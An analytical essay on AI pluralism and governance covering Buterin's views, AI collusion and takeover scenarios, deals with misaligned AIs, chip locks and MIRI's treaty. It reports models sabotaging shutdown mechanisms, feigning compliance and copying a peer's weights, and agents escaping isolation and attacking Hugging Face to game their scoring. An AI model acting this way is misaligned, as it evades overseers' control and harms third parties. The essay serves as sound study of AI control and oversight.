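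His preference for eight years is supported by the fact that a slower pace shrinks leads. If two developers are six months apart, the gap is an eighth of a four-year path but only a sixteenth of an eight-year one. With exponential growth, halving the growth rate would reduce a fourfold lead to a twofold one. But this works only if everyone slows down. A developer that slows down alone falls behind, which may upset the balance. One of the main questions in the debate was whether anyone can influence the pace of AI at all.

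Buterin named two main risks. The first is that powerful AI will spread to people who use it to cause a catastrophe. The second, which Coinlive reports is the one that keeps him awake at night, is that AI will make authoritarian control permanent and inescapable. Giving everyone the most powerful AI would make it harder for anyone to rule the world but easier for a small group to devastate it, and giving it only to one trusted body would do the reverse. A balance among a limited number of developers is a compromise, and its safety depends on how many there are and how evenly matched they stay.

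### How close the developers are

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of the model's skill at hacking, and expected other companies to need 6 to 12 months to match it. Outside tests in May suggested that OpenAI had already matched it. This example involves only one skill and two companies, but it suggests that a lead can disappear quickly.

Two companies with nearly equal AIs are still far from a polytheistic world of many AIs. Equally good AIs also don't make their owners equally powerful, because in a conflict the number of copies each side could run might matter as much as how capable each copy was.

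A company can also keep its best model private. Rivals then can't train on the model's answers, and a government trying to preserve a balance between AIs would have trouble measuring that balance. Even when everyone can test the models, two with the same average score may differ greatly in one dangerous skill, such as hacking.

Whether a small gap widens depends on how much AI speeds up AI research. As long as people must do part of the work, they limit that speedup.

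Suppose AI does a share f of research work instantly, and the rest takes as long as before. Research then goes 1/(1 − f) times as fast, which is twice as fast if AI does half the work, 10 times as fast at 90%, and 100 times as fast at 99%. Automating the last few tasks therefore matters far more than automating the first half. A company that got from 90% to 99% a few months before its rivals could pull away from them, even if the race had looked close.

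### Racing to be the careful one

Buterin wrote about the balance of power again in November 2026, in his reply to a plan Scott Alexander had defended. Under that plan, careful companies race ahead of careless ones and then pause together to make one AI safe. Buterin has only "medium confidence" in his views on this and thinks anyone with more confidence is crazy.

Buterin judges the plan by a standard he learned from Alexander, which is to treat others in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. Alexander once distinguished asymmetric weapons such as logical debate, which work better for people who are right, from symmetric ones such as violence, which work equally well for anyone. Buterin thinks the plan abandons these ideals. A faster AI programme rewards whichever developer is quickest, and almost all developers believe they are among the good ones.

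If several laboratories followed the plan, they would race one another. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) reports Buterin's warning that each might treat a competitor's faster work or weaker safeguards as a threat, even though all of them claimed to be protecting the public. The pressure to stay ahead would reward secrecy and leave each laboratory trusting fewer people. Buterin also objected that the plan assumes developers can align a powerful system, separate its abilities from its safety, and keep control of it during a high-pressure race.

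Alexander has a reasonable answer to the moral argument. A rule that would be good if everyone followed it may do little good when others are already breaking it, and if a careful company stops, a less careful one may take the lead. But the plan also needs a lead long enough for months of safety work. OpenAI seems to have matched Mythos Preview so quickly that a single careful company may never have that much time. Unless the companies secretly have much larger leads, they would have to do the safety work together, which requires the trust that racing tends to destroy.

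Buterin would rather spread defensive AI tools widely, so that no organisation holds a decisive advantage. He sympathises with laboratories that publish their weights, in China and elsewhere, and finds it hard to take seriously the charge that they are "distillation attackers". According to EconoTimes, he argues that the big laboratories' plans for sharing the benefits of AI focus on their own countries and contain nothing that others could enforce. Countries that expect to be left out have a good reason to want models nobody can take away from them. Publishing weights also makes it harder to keep a dangerous model from a group like Aum Shinrikyo, so it is safest for models the world could already defend itself against.

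He also suggested a "transparent sandbox", in which several countries would each hold part of one model's weights, making it harder for any one organisation to control the whole model. If the model could run only with all the parts, any country could stop it by switching off its own. This would balance power among the people in charge of one AI rather than among many AIs, so it wouldn't depend on rival AIs growing at the same speed. But it would work only while the AI couldn't copy itself elsewhere, and each country would have to trust that the others weren't training a complete model of their own.

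## Whether misaligned AIs would check one another or join forces

Several equally strong AIs could prevent any one of them from ruling the world and still not protect people. In the late eighteenth century, Russia, Prussia and Austria were wary rivals, and they kept the balance among themselves by dividing up Poland until none of it was left. A balance among AIs protects people only if at least one strong AI is on their side, or if the AIs can't agree on how to share the world.

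### Shared faults and pacts

If developers train their AIs by similar methods on similar data, the AIs may all go wrong in similar ways, which is called correlated misalignment. This differs from collusion, in which AIs act together against people. AIs with the same fault might never collude, and collusion might occur even among AIs with unrelated goals.

Suppose each of the five leading AIs has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the chances are independent, there is about a 97% chance that at least one is aligned (1 − 0.5⁵). If all the developers use one method that works for every AI or for none, the chance is only 50%, the same as with a single AI.

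Abram Demski expected something close to misaligned AIs joining forces. In the discussion of *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*, he argued that even hundreds or thousands of top companies would all use similar methods and data. He added that contaminated training data had already made one AI act like another.

An aligned AI also has to be capable enough to check misaligned ones. Daniel Kokotajlo would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader, but he expects the extra work of aligning an AI to set a careful company back by more than that. Tom Davidson, who thinks the world could survive a longer lead, is more optimistic. He argued that if one laboratory solves alignment and the others fail, its AI could still help defend everyone, and he counted this as a reason not to merge all the projects.

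### Would one of them inform on the rest?

Lukas Finnveden raised the problem of collusion in the same discussion in July 2025. He thought that if there were several misaligned superintelligences and no aligned one, they would probably be willing and able to overthrow humanity together and "divide the spoils". He liked the idea of having different companies' AIs run different military units, but it wouldn't help if all those AIs were misaligned and cooperated.

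A commenter called GideonF doubted that the AIs would side with one another. One of three AIs might prefer to help people defeat the other two in exchange for, say, 80% of the resources humanity could ever reach, since a three-way split would give it only a third. Davidson pointed out that a single defector might be enough, because it could inform on all the others.

Finnveden favoured offering such deals, but he didn't think they would reliably prevent a takeover by AIs that were far smarter than people, were used everywhere and wanted a lot of resources. Such AIs would probably find a way to talk to one another. People probably wouldn't make a credible offer of a large share of the future, and giving that much away would itself be a serious loss. Once the AIs were capable enough, people probably couldn't tell which faction was misaligned, or which technical proposals would leave people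 in charge.

Davidson replied that AIs can talk to people at least as easily as to one another. He thought people had the advantage in making promises, because they have legal institutions they mean to uphold. AIs plotting a takeover intend to break the law and lie, which gives each of them reason to doubt the others. He compared them to revolutionaries, who often turn on one another after they win. He also thought that some evidence of a plot would be easy to understand, such as an AI trying to copy itself off its developer's computers.

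Finnveden answered that the AIs wouldn't need to rely on promises if they could arrange for each to keep some bargaining power after the takeover. The powers that partitioned Poland didn't have to trust one another either, since each kept its army. He also thought there was a less than 50% chance that people would offer enough, even if a large offer would save them. Davidson conceded that superintelligent AIs would eventually be good at making deals and that humanity might not, but noted that only a few people would have to agree to pay. Finnveden said that a few people can't give an AI lasting legal rights, though an AI with modest wants might settle for "a big bitcoin wallet".

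### Three AIs and a human coalition

An example with invented numbers makes it easier to see what the disagreement depends on. Three equally strong misaligned AIs are considering a joint takeover that would succeed 80% of the time. Each thinks there is a 75% chance that the others would then honour an equal split. A coalition of governments offers a reward to the first AI that informs on the other two, but the informer gets it only if people believe the accusation and then keep their promise. An AI that gets neither a share nor the reward ends up with nothing.

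The first case is an AI that values twice the resources exactly twice as much. Joining the plot is worth 0.8 × 0.75 × ⅓, or 0.2, of all resources to this AI. If there is an 80% chance that people believe the AI and a 50% chance that they then pay, informing is worth 0.4 times the reward. People would therefore have to offer more than half of all resources to make informing the better choice.

An AI that wants only 1% of the world would be fully satisfied with a third of it. Joining therefore gives it a 60% chance of getting all it wants, while informing gives it at most a 40% chance.

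| Case | People believe the accusation | People pay | The AIs honour the split | Reward needed if the AI always wants more | Reward needed if 1% satisfies the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak promise | 80% | 50% | 75% | 50% | No reward is enough |
| Strong promise | 80% | 90% | 75% | 28% | 0.8% |
| Strong promise, but people can seldom judge | 20% | 90% | 75% | No reward is enough | No reward is enough |
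| Weak promise, but the AIs distrust one another | 80% | 50% | 25% | 17% | 0.5% |

People can make up for a promise they may not keep by offering a resource-hungry AI more, but this doesn't work with an easily satisfied AI, which cares only about how likely it is to get its 1%. A very small offer can win over such an AI, but only if people keep their word. If people can rarely tell a true accusation from a false one, no offer works on either kind of AI.

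Suspicion among the AIs would lower the reward needed for one of them to inform. If one AI thinks each of the other two has a 30% chance of informing, the plot has only a 49% chance of staying secret, and the reward needed in the first case falls from 50% to about 25%. Competition authorities exploit the same suspicion among companies when they grant immunity to the first one that confesses to price-fixing.

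### Holding an AI to a bargain

Thane Ruthenis, another participant in the 2025 discussion, thought any bargain between ordinary humans and a superintelligence would be fake. People couldn't enforce or verify it, so the AI would betray them as soon as they stopped being useful. Asking the AI for tools to bind it wouldn't help, because it would supply tools that didn't work. Even if it gave a mathematical proof, it might be exploiting a bug in the program that checked the proof or a predictable human misunderstanding.

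His objection is hard to answer when the reward is large. If an informer receives half the world and its two rivals have just lost, it may be strong enough to take the other half. The objection has much less force if the AI is weak, the reward is modest and people can immediately check what it gives them.

*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* relies on the difference between evidence of misalignment, some of which people can verify immediately, and a promise not to take over, which they usually can't verify until later. In one of its examples, a developer could offer future resources to a misaligned AI it has already withdrawn from use if the AI reviews its past work and points out where its copies secretly sabotaged safety research.

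The withdrawn AI might accept a deal because it has no better way to get what it wants. *Making deals with early schemers*, a proposal from the AI safety group Redwood Research, concerns AIs of this kind, which conspire against people but are too weak to have a reasonable chance of taking over. Buck Shlegeris, who wrote it with two colleagues, granted in his summary, *Linkpost* (2025), that AIs strong enough to take over probably wouldn't want such a deal. A commenter on the proposal thought the case for making offers was extremely strong if the AI gained less from each additional resource, since winning its cooperation would take a tiny fraction of the future's resources.

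Even these smaller deals might fail. As *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* points out, an AI company has no authority to give away what belongs to future generations. If AI improves very quickly, a developer may also have little time between being able to control its AI without paying it and facing an AI too strong to accept anything the developer can offer. If an AI would be happy with something trivial, its developer may have a moral duty to provide it anyway, which leaves less to bargain with. One reader expected governments to take an "extremely grim view" of private individuals who negotiated with an AI they knew to be misaligned.

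Better ways of making promises could also help misaligned AIs join forces. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls a commitment credible when others believe its maker will keep it, for example because the maker could not break it or would lose a great deal by doing so. It describes the ability to make such commitments as dual-use. If engineers find a way to bind an AI to a bargain with people, AIs may be able to use it to bind one another. Davidson worried that they might do this without people noticing.

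People's bargaining position may also get worse with time. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models how people and AIs that don't care about them would divide resources. If AIs compete to work with people, people's share rises, but never above the fraction of its output that an AI would lose without them. If an AI would lose a fifth of its output, for example, people can get at most a fifth of the resources. Once the AI can run its own factories and power stations, people lose that leverage. The model assumes that AIs will become this independent, but if they do, people should build whatever makes bargains binding while they can still halt AI development.

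### Experiments on teams of AI agents

Researchers have begun to test whether current AI models conspire. In *Colosseum*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave teams of agents cooperative jobs such as scheduling meetings, dividing up software tasks and transferring hospital patients. Across 19 models, they measured whether two agents given a private channel gained at the others' expense, compared with a team that had only a public channel.

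The pair gained an advantage in 11 of the 19 models with no instruction to collude, and in 15 when the researchers told it to maximise its joint reward. The first result is weak evidence of collusion, because any gain above zero counted. If the channel made no difference, random variation would still produce gains in 11 or more models about a third of the time, but in 15 or more only about 1% of the time. So the experiment is much stronger evidence that models will collude when told to than that they collude unprompted.

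Some agents also colluded only "on paper", meaning they planned collusion in their messages but often didn't act on it. Agents in the hospital task did best when their coalition included the agent that controlled supplies. Auditing the private channel and checking agents' claims against independent information each significantly reduced collusion. Most of the teams were copies of one model, so the results are weak evidence of how rival companies' AIs would treat one another.

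*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* came closer to testing Davidson's hope that an AI would inform on others. It covered eight models from American and Chinese companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek. The researchers told each model about its past dealings with another AI, then gave it a task that conflicted with keeping that AI running. In one scenario, described in Toback's *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That* (2026), a fictional company ordered Google's Gemini 3 Pro to decommission a server, which would shut down the other AI.

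All eight models protected their peers in at least some trials without being asked, at rates of up to 99%. They made deliberate errors, disabled shutdown mechanisms, pretended to comply, and copied the other model's weights elsewhere. They were more protective of cooperative peers, but they also protected some that they recognised as uncooperative. Having a peer also affected how they protected themselves. According to *From Safety Risk to Design Principle* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash tampered with its own shutdown mechanism 2.3% of the time when it was alone and nearly 100% of the time when a peer was present. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 instead openly refused to do the job and argued that the other AI deserved an appeal.

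An open refusal is much safer than secret sabotage, because people can see it and find another way to switch the AI off. But an AI that won't help shut down another AI also might not reliably report its misconduct. The researchers suggested to Fortune (2026) that the models might be imitating human concern for others or have a general aversion to harming other agents. Neither explanation involves a plan to gain power. An AI that protects a peer out of something like sympathy might also hesitate to join a plot against people, though these experiments didn't test that.

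### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents joined forces on a much larger scale. The company was testing tens of thousands of them on cybersecurity and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI hadn't authorised. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is an account of the incident by two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research.

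Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and they were looking for a way to trick the program that scored them. The investigators classified the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when recruitment peaked. Ninety-seven wanted information about the scoring or access to it, and 21 wanted to help their peers or the group. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their instructions, but this rarely stopped them. One agent called the attack malicious and refused to take part.

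No agent in the investigators' records tried to alert a human, and only three to six considered it. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that one AI will expose the rest, but it was a poor test of Davidson's proposal because nobody had offered the agents any reward for informing, and some that considered it saw no way to reach a person. Developers could easily give every agent a way to report misconduct and a reason to do so, then see whether any report it.

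About 95% of the agents were copies of a single research model, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public. They had the same kind of task and were all trying to trick the same scoring program, and one agent's success took nothing away from another's. One researcher noted that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in some situations, which may have made them more likely to help. It would therefore be unwise to count a thousand copies of one model as a thousand independent powers in a balance of power.

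Rival companies' AIs would find it harder to join forces, because they might have incompatible goals and would have to agree on how to divide any gains. The July incident can't show whether they would manage it, because both models came from OpenAI. There is better evidence that they share faults. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens of incidents of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies, and that Anthropic's agents have also broken out of test environments to cheat. This suggests that separate companies' training can produce the same kinds of misbehavior, although cheating on tests doesn't give AIs a common goal.

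The investigation also shows how hard it is to keep monitors separate from the AIs they monitor. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, and could read only a small part themselves in their six days at OpenAI. They delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR noticed no lies in Sol's analysis but couldn't rule them out.

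Mohseni shows why this matters in a population of competing AIs, where those that keep more resources spread faster. Aligned AIs are at a disadvantage because they leave some resources to people, so they last only if monitors penalise misaligned AIs heavily enough. Suppose aligned AIs leave people 10% of their resources, and monitors catch a misaligned AI 80% of the time and take half of what it has. The average penalty is then 40%, well above the 10% that aligned AIs give up. But if the monitors come from the same population, they catch fewer misaligned AIs as more of the monitors become misaligned. Once misaligned AIs exceed 75% of the population (1 − 0.1/0.4), the average penalty drops below 10% and they take over. If aligned AIs leave people 30%, the tipping point falls to 25%.

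Monitors from a different developer would make this kind of collapse less likely, but only if they don't share the fault they are looking for, as with AIs that check software for flaws. Pluralists therefore need developers that train their AIs differently from one another, not just more developers.

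## Slowing AI without a world sovereign

Cleaner air, secure software and AIs trained differently enough to check one another would all take years to develop. Critics told Buterin that superintelligence might come sooner, so someone also had to slow the dangerous work. According to the central-control argument, only an actor with worldwide control could do that. Pluralists therefore need a way to delay superintelligence without creating such an actor.

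In *d/acc*, Buterin admits that his 2023 essay offered only vague appeals not to build risky forms of superintelligence. He then asks what regulation he would support if the risk was high and superintelligence might be five years away. His first choice is legal liability. If he became convinced the world needed something stronger, he would choose a soft pause.

He is wary of detailed rules because they go out of date. A 2024 California bill, SB-1047, would have required developers to take safety measures with models that cost more than $100 million to train. By the end of the year, the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a leading model for about $6 million.

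### Making someone pay

Liability means that whoever causes harm has to pay for it. Existing courts can enforce liability, so it needs no new authority. It also doesn't depend on how developers train their models. But an AI's mistake may involve several people, and lawmakers have to decide which of them should pay.

Buterin would start by making users liable, because they decide what an AI is used for. If users had to pay for any harm their AI caused, they would want tools that respond closely to their instructions and would avoid AIs that act on their own for long periods. Some users are too poor or too well hidden to sue, but the average customer isn't, so developers would still have to convince customers that a product was safe.

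Companies that offer AI as a service (deployers) and companies that build it (developers) can usually afford to pay damages, and they have a lot of influence over a model's safety. Buterin compares their liability to a tax on control. People could build things they don't control, but anyone who kept control of an AI would have to use perhaps 20% of that control for society's purposes. Deployer liability would do little about a free model that someone runs at home, though he expects the most powerful models to be closed.

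To encourage better security, he would also consider holding owners liable when an AI seizes their equipment and uses it to cause a catastrophe. This may seem unfair, since the owners are victims too and a small clinic can't keep out a superintelligence. But the clinic could buy insurance, and its insurer could require basic precautions.

None of this applies to militaries, which Buterin thinks are the most likely source of a disaster with superintelligent AI. He points to biology, where militaries have been willing to do frightening things and can easily make mistakes. A government can usually protect its own military from lawsuits, and he expects governments to exempt militaries and the companies that work closely with them from safety rules as well.

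Liability also does little to deter the largest harms. Suppose a company worth $500 billion can gain $50 billion by skipping safety work that would prevent a 1% chance of a $100 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $1 trillion, twenty times the gain. But the shareholders can't lose more than the company, so their expected loss is only about $5 billion, and the gamble looks worthwhile to them. Compulsory insurance would help with smaller disasters, but after human extinction nobody would be left to pay or collect damages.

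### Three signatures a week

The soft pause would give the world the ability to cut its available computing power by 90 to 99% for one or two years. Under Buterin's proposal, every industrial AI chip would come with a second, trusted chip that let it keep running only if it received three digital signatures each week, one from each of three major international bodies. At least one of the bodies would have no military ties.

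A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. All AI chips worldwide would need the same three signatures, one from each body, so the bodies couldn't approve a friendly country's chips and refuse a rival's. If any one body withheld its signature, every chip would stop within a week. The trusted chip could also require proof that the bodies had published their signatures on a blockchain, which would keep them from secretly passing signatures to a favoured user.

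Locking the chips is meant to prevent military exemptions. A government can exempt its army from a law that shuts down data centres, but the army's locked chips would stop with everyone else's. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin warned that armed forces would push hard to be left out of any treaty on advanced hardware, and that if they succeeded, military-only progress might increase the danger. The lock makes an exemption harder to arrange, but an army could still try to order chips without locks, so inspectors would have to watch the factories.

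Buterin also wants to limit everybody equally. He contrasts this with a proposal by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Aschenbrenner argues that the United States should race to a decisive advantage and then essentially force China to accept a cap on its computers. Buterin thinks this plan could combine the dangers of a race with those of central control.

Requiring all three signatures makes the chips easy to stop, whether or not there is a good reason. Suppose each body has a 5% chance per year of withholding its signature wrongly, perhaps because of hackers or a political dispute, and a 70% chance of recognising a real emergency in time. If each acts independently, the chance of a false stop in any year is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, and the chance that at least one body stops the chips in a real emergency is 1 − 0.3³, or about 97%. If two signatures were enough to keep the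 chips running, false stops would fall to about 0.7% per year, but the chance of stopping in an emergency would fall to 78%. Buterin's version suits people who fear a takeover much more than an interruption. But after two or three false stops, governments whose hospitals and banks relied on AI might demand a way to run the chips without all three signatures.

The locks would also take time to matter, because existing chips don't have them. If the world's stock of AI computing power doubled every year and every new chip had a lock, locked chips would make up 90% of the total after more than three years and 99% after nearly seven. Retiring old chips or gathering them into guarded buildings would shorten the wait.

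Home computers would have no lock. Buterin wants to avoid putting spy chips in people's laptops or forcing harsh measures on small countries, and he expects the nuisance of getting weekly signatures to discourage anyone from extending the scheme to consumers. But the exemption leaves a gap. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its proposed treaty puts the H100, a common Nvidia AI chip, at 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer hardware. A government that bought 100,000 gaming computers might therefore have the equivalent of 10,000 to 33,000 H100s, though slow connections between them would make it harder to train one large model. Buterin can accept some computing outside the scheme because he isn't trying to stop all of it. But he also expects a laptop to match today's supercomputers in about five years. By then, the scheme would have to cover laptops or stop working, perhaps before locked chips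 made up 99% of the total.

### MIRI's treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for MIRI, proposes a much stricter alternative. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned superintelligence and limited how much computing power anyone could use to train an AI. Developers could freely train a model with up to 10²² arithmetic operations. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the training, and the developer could use only methods on an approved list. Above 10²⁴, the coalition would ban training, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. DeepSeek's R1 model, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, was above that limit. People could keep using models that already existed but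 couldn't train them much further.

Within 120 days, members would have to move every cluster of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, into monitored buildings. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. That many chips would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to reach the banned level. Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which calls for a similar worldwide ban, suggests making it illegal for anyone to keep more than eight of the best chips from 2024 without monitoring.

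Inspectors would have a good chance of finding large data centres. Very few companies can make advanced AI chips, and a single Dutch firm, ASML, supplies the machines for making the best ones. A data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips uses as much power as a small city and is visible from satellites. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, a page on the book's website, estimates that even a 10,000-chip data centre hidden inside a mountain would need roughly one tank truck of fuel every day if it generated its own power from diesel.

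Counting chips wouldn't be enough if research continued. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to train an AI of a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that now takes 10²⁴ operations to train would take fewer than 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone could train it without an inspector's approval. This is close to Buterin's figure of five years for a laptop to catch up.

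They would therefore restrict research that makes AI more capable or cheaper to train. Inspectors would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations, while whistleblowers could claim asylum abroad. The leading companies employ only about 5,000 researchers, so governments might be able to follow many of them. But a few people developing an entirely different kind of AI on ordinary computers could escape notice. Buterin's lock is much less intrusive because it doesn't interfere with research, but for the same reason, better algorithms will eventually defeat it.

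| | Soft pause | MIRI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| What it limits | The running of industrial AI chips | Large training runs and some research |
| When it takes effect | After warning signs of a catastrophe | Once countries have joined |
| Who decides | Any one of three bodies can stop the chips | The United States and China, each with a veto |
| Enforcement | Locks in the chips and random inspections | Inspections, sanctions and, as a last resort, force |
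| Duration | One or two years | Until superintelligence is safe to build, perhaps decades |

Scher and colleagues argue against waiting for warning signs because nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. Once someone has trained a dangerous model, governments also have to control who runs it, which is more invasive than limiting training. The soft pause would work better in that situation because it stops chips from running models as well as training them. The difference between controlling training and controlling use already matters for models such as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic kept from the public.

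The longer the delay must last, the more countries have to cooperate. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody else had to, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years. By that estimate, the two governments could arrange a pause as long as Buterin's without coercing anyone. A halt of several decades would need nearly every country to join and some way of stopping those that refused.

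### From destroying chips to counting them

The treaty differs greatly from the pivotal acts that MIRI's founder once hoped a safe AI would perform. MIRI said in a 2024 strategy update that until recently it had "much more hope" in using aligned AI to deal with the spread of AGI than in an international agreement. It changed its mind because it had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, and because the public and policymakers had taken its warnings more seriously than it expected. Its new aim was an agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. If governments weren't ready for that, it wanted them to build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical ability to stop later.

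Melting the world's GPUs would have required an AGI controlled by one careful group. Under MIRI's treaty, governments would count and monitor the chips, which would not require an AGI. The treaty is closer to Critch's pivotal process than to a pivotal act. It also differs from MAGIC, whose members would build advanced AI together. *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*, on the book's website, rejects such joint projects, arguing that with present knowledge "it doesn't matter who's in charge".

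This removes one of the pluralist's main objections to a central controller, since the treaty would leave no superintelligence that could turn on the people it served, but the risk of permanent tyranny remains. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, written for MIRI, Barnett and Scher (2025) rated an off switch followed by a halt as having a low risk of war or of losing control to AI, and a medium risk of locking in something bad, such as a global authoritarian regime. They gave the same medium rating for lock-in to a future in which governments mostly left AI companies alone.

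### Would whoever held the switch rule the world?

Bostrom's definition gives a singleton two powers, security against every threat and control over matters such as taxes and territory. Liability gives nobody either power, and neither does the soft pause on its own. The three bodies could only stop everyone's chips together, including their own. They couldn't use the chips for their own purposes, give anyone orders, set a tax or move a border. These limits make them similar to the curators that Buterin admired in 2016.

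Even so, a body might use the threat of a shutdown to demand something else. The threat would be most useful to a country that depended little on AI, because a shutdown would hurt that country less than its rivals. The country would need to capture only one of the three bodies. But if the demands became intolerable, governments could remove the locks or make chips without them. The bodies would have no army to prevent this, so it would be hard for them to become rulers.

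The same weakness would let a country cheat. If one great power secretly made unlocked chips, it could race ahead while everyone else paused, which might be worse than no pause. The others would have to accept this or force it to stop. An alliance strong enough to take a great power's most valuable technology could probably make it obey on other matters too, and would then be the kind of world ruler that pluralists wanted to avoid.

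The best reply is that states can cooperate for one purpose while remaining separate. After the 1991 Gulf War, United Nations inspectors oversaw the destruction of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction without the UN becoming a world government. But Iraq had just lost a war and had no nuclear weapons. The treaty's drafters rely on similar cases, such as the cyber-attack that wrecked Iranian centrifuges and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in 2025. None of these cases shows how an alliance could safely force the United States or China to comply.

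Under MIRI's treaty, members could respond to an attempt to build superintelligence with sanctions, then with sabotage or military strikes on the chips. They could not annex territory or change a government, and they would have to stop once the threat was gone. A country could leave with a year's notice, but it would first have to disable or hand over its larger chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. Members could still attack it afterwards if it tried to build superintelligence.

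The treaty would be strictest with the countries least able to build superintelligence. France or Brazil could recommend changes, but decisions would be made by a council whose only initial members would be the United States and China. Neither France nor Brazil could leave and build its own large AI systems, so on AI they would be close to living under a world government. The United States and China could each block any decision, including a surprise inspection of their own sites. If one of them cheated, the other would have to find out through its own spies and could not bomb the data centres without risking nuclear war. The treaty wouldn't create a singleton while the two powers could block each other, but if they agreed, no other country could resist them on AI.

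The book's website offers a draft treaty that spreads power more widely. Article III would create a council of 15 countries, made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members. The council would take most decisions by majority vote, without vetoes. This would be fairer to France and Brazil, but the strongest countries could be outvoted, which was Stalin's reason for refusing international control of nuclear energy.

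Hardware locks could make force less necessary. In their notes on withdrawal, Scher and colleagues suggest that America and China could install switches in each other's data centres, or that all new chips could require regular approval from several countries. If a country left the agreement, the others would stop approving its chips and would not have to bomb them. Buterin's lock is very similar, but it stops every chip or none, so it can't be used to bully one country or to punish a single cheat. With a lock that can single out a cheat, a powerful alliance could also cut off any country it disliked.

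Yudkowsky and Soares think people exaggerate the threat that a ban poses to freedom. In *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, they say that governments already ban chemical weapons without becoming totalitarian, and that the ban they propose would bind governments as well as companies. Scher and colleagues add that without a treaty, one to ten people might control an aligned superintelligence. These are good reasons to prefer a ban to an unrestricted race. But AI chips are harder to police than most weapons, because nearly every business may have a legitimate use for them. Chip inspectors have to know something about what the chips are computing, whereas uranium inspectors don't need to know what people do with the electricity from a nuclear power station.

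The book's website also warns that the longer the world waits, the more a ban will intrude on personal freedom, because chips will spread and building dangerous AI will take fewer of them. This gives pluralists who expect to need a halt eventually a reason to support a narrow one early.

### Where governments stand

By December 2026 no government had adopted anything like either scheme. After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China, in its account, called for keeping AI "always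 under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), no written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

These steps resemble the start of the path MIRI laid out in May, which begins with joint promises about the use of AI and domestic tracking of chips. The two countries would then open secure lines between officials and tell each other about large training runs, and only later negotiate verifiable limits. A channel for incidents fits this plan, but it is still far from a verifiable limit on training.

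On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and promised to share warnings about serious incidents. In *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), The Next Web reported that the Call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The signatories couldn't enforce a pause without the United States and China, the two countries that lead in AI.

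Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). Even if countries meet his deadline and decide to put locks in new chips, factories will have spent another year making chips without them.

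## Losing control without a takeover, and the proposal to merge with machines

People might lose their say over the future even if governments delay superintelligence for long enough, the defences work, and many strong AIs keep one another in check, so that no misaligned AI ever takes over. Buterin raised this in 2023 as a further objection to polytheistic AI, writing that even a stable balance among the AIs would result in "a universe where humans are pets".

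### Life under friendly machines

Buterin asked people to name a future with superintelligent AI, from science fiction or elsewhere, that they would want to live in. By far the most common answer was the Culture, the interstellar civilisation in Iain Banks's novels. Its human citizens are comfortable and healthy, and most choose to die after about 400 years, apparently out of boredom. They share the Culture with superintelligent AIs called Minds, which are friendly but completely in charge. Buterin observed that when humans in the novels do something important, they are nearly always working for a Mind that could have done it better.

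In Star Trek, by contrast, ordinary humans give orders to the ship's computer. Buterin doubts that this could last, because the captain would be much less intelligent and less informed than the computer, and a rival civilisation that let its computers decide would do better. He imagines that about a decade later, computers would fly the ships alone, and nobody would need wide corridors or artificial gravity. The computers might also talk their way out of obeying. He compares them to an adult who is legally the slave of an eight-year-old and could probably persuade the child to sign a paper freeing the adult.

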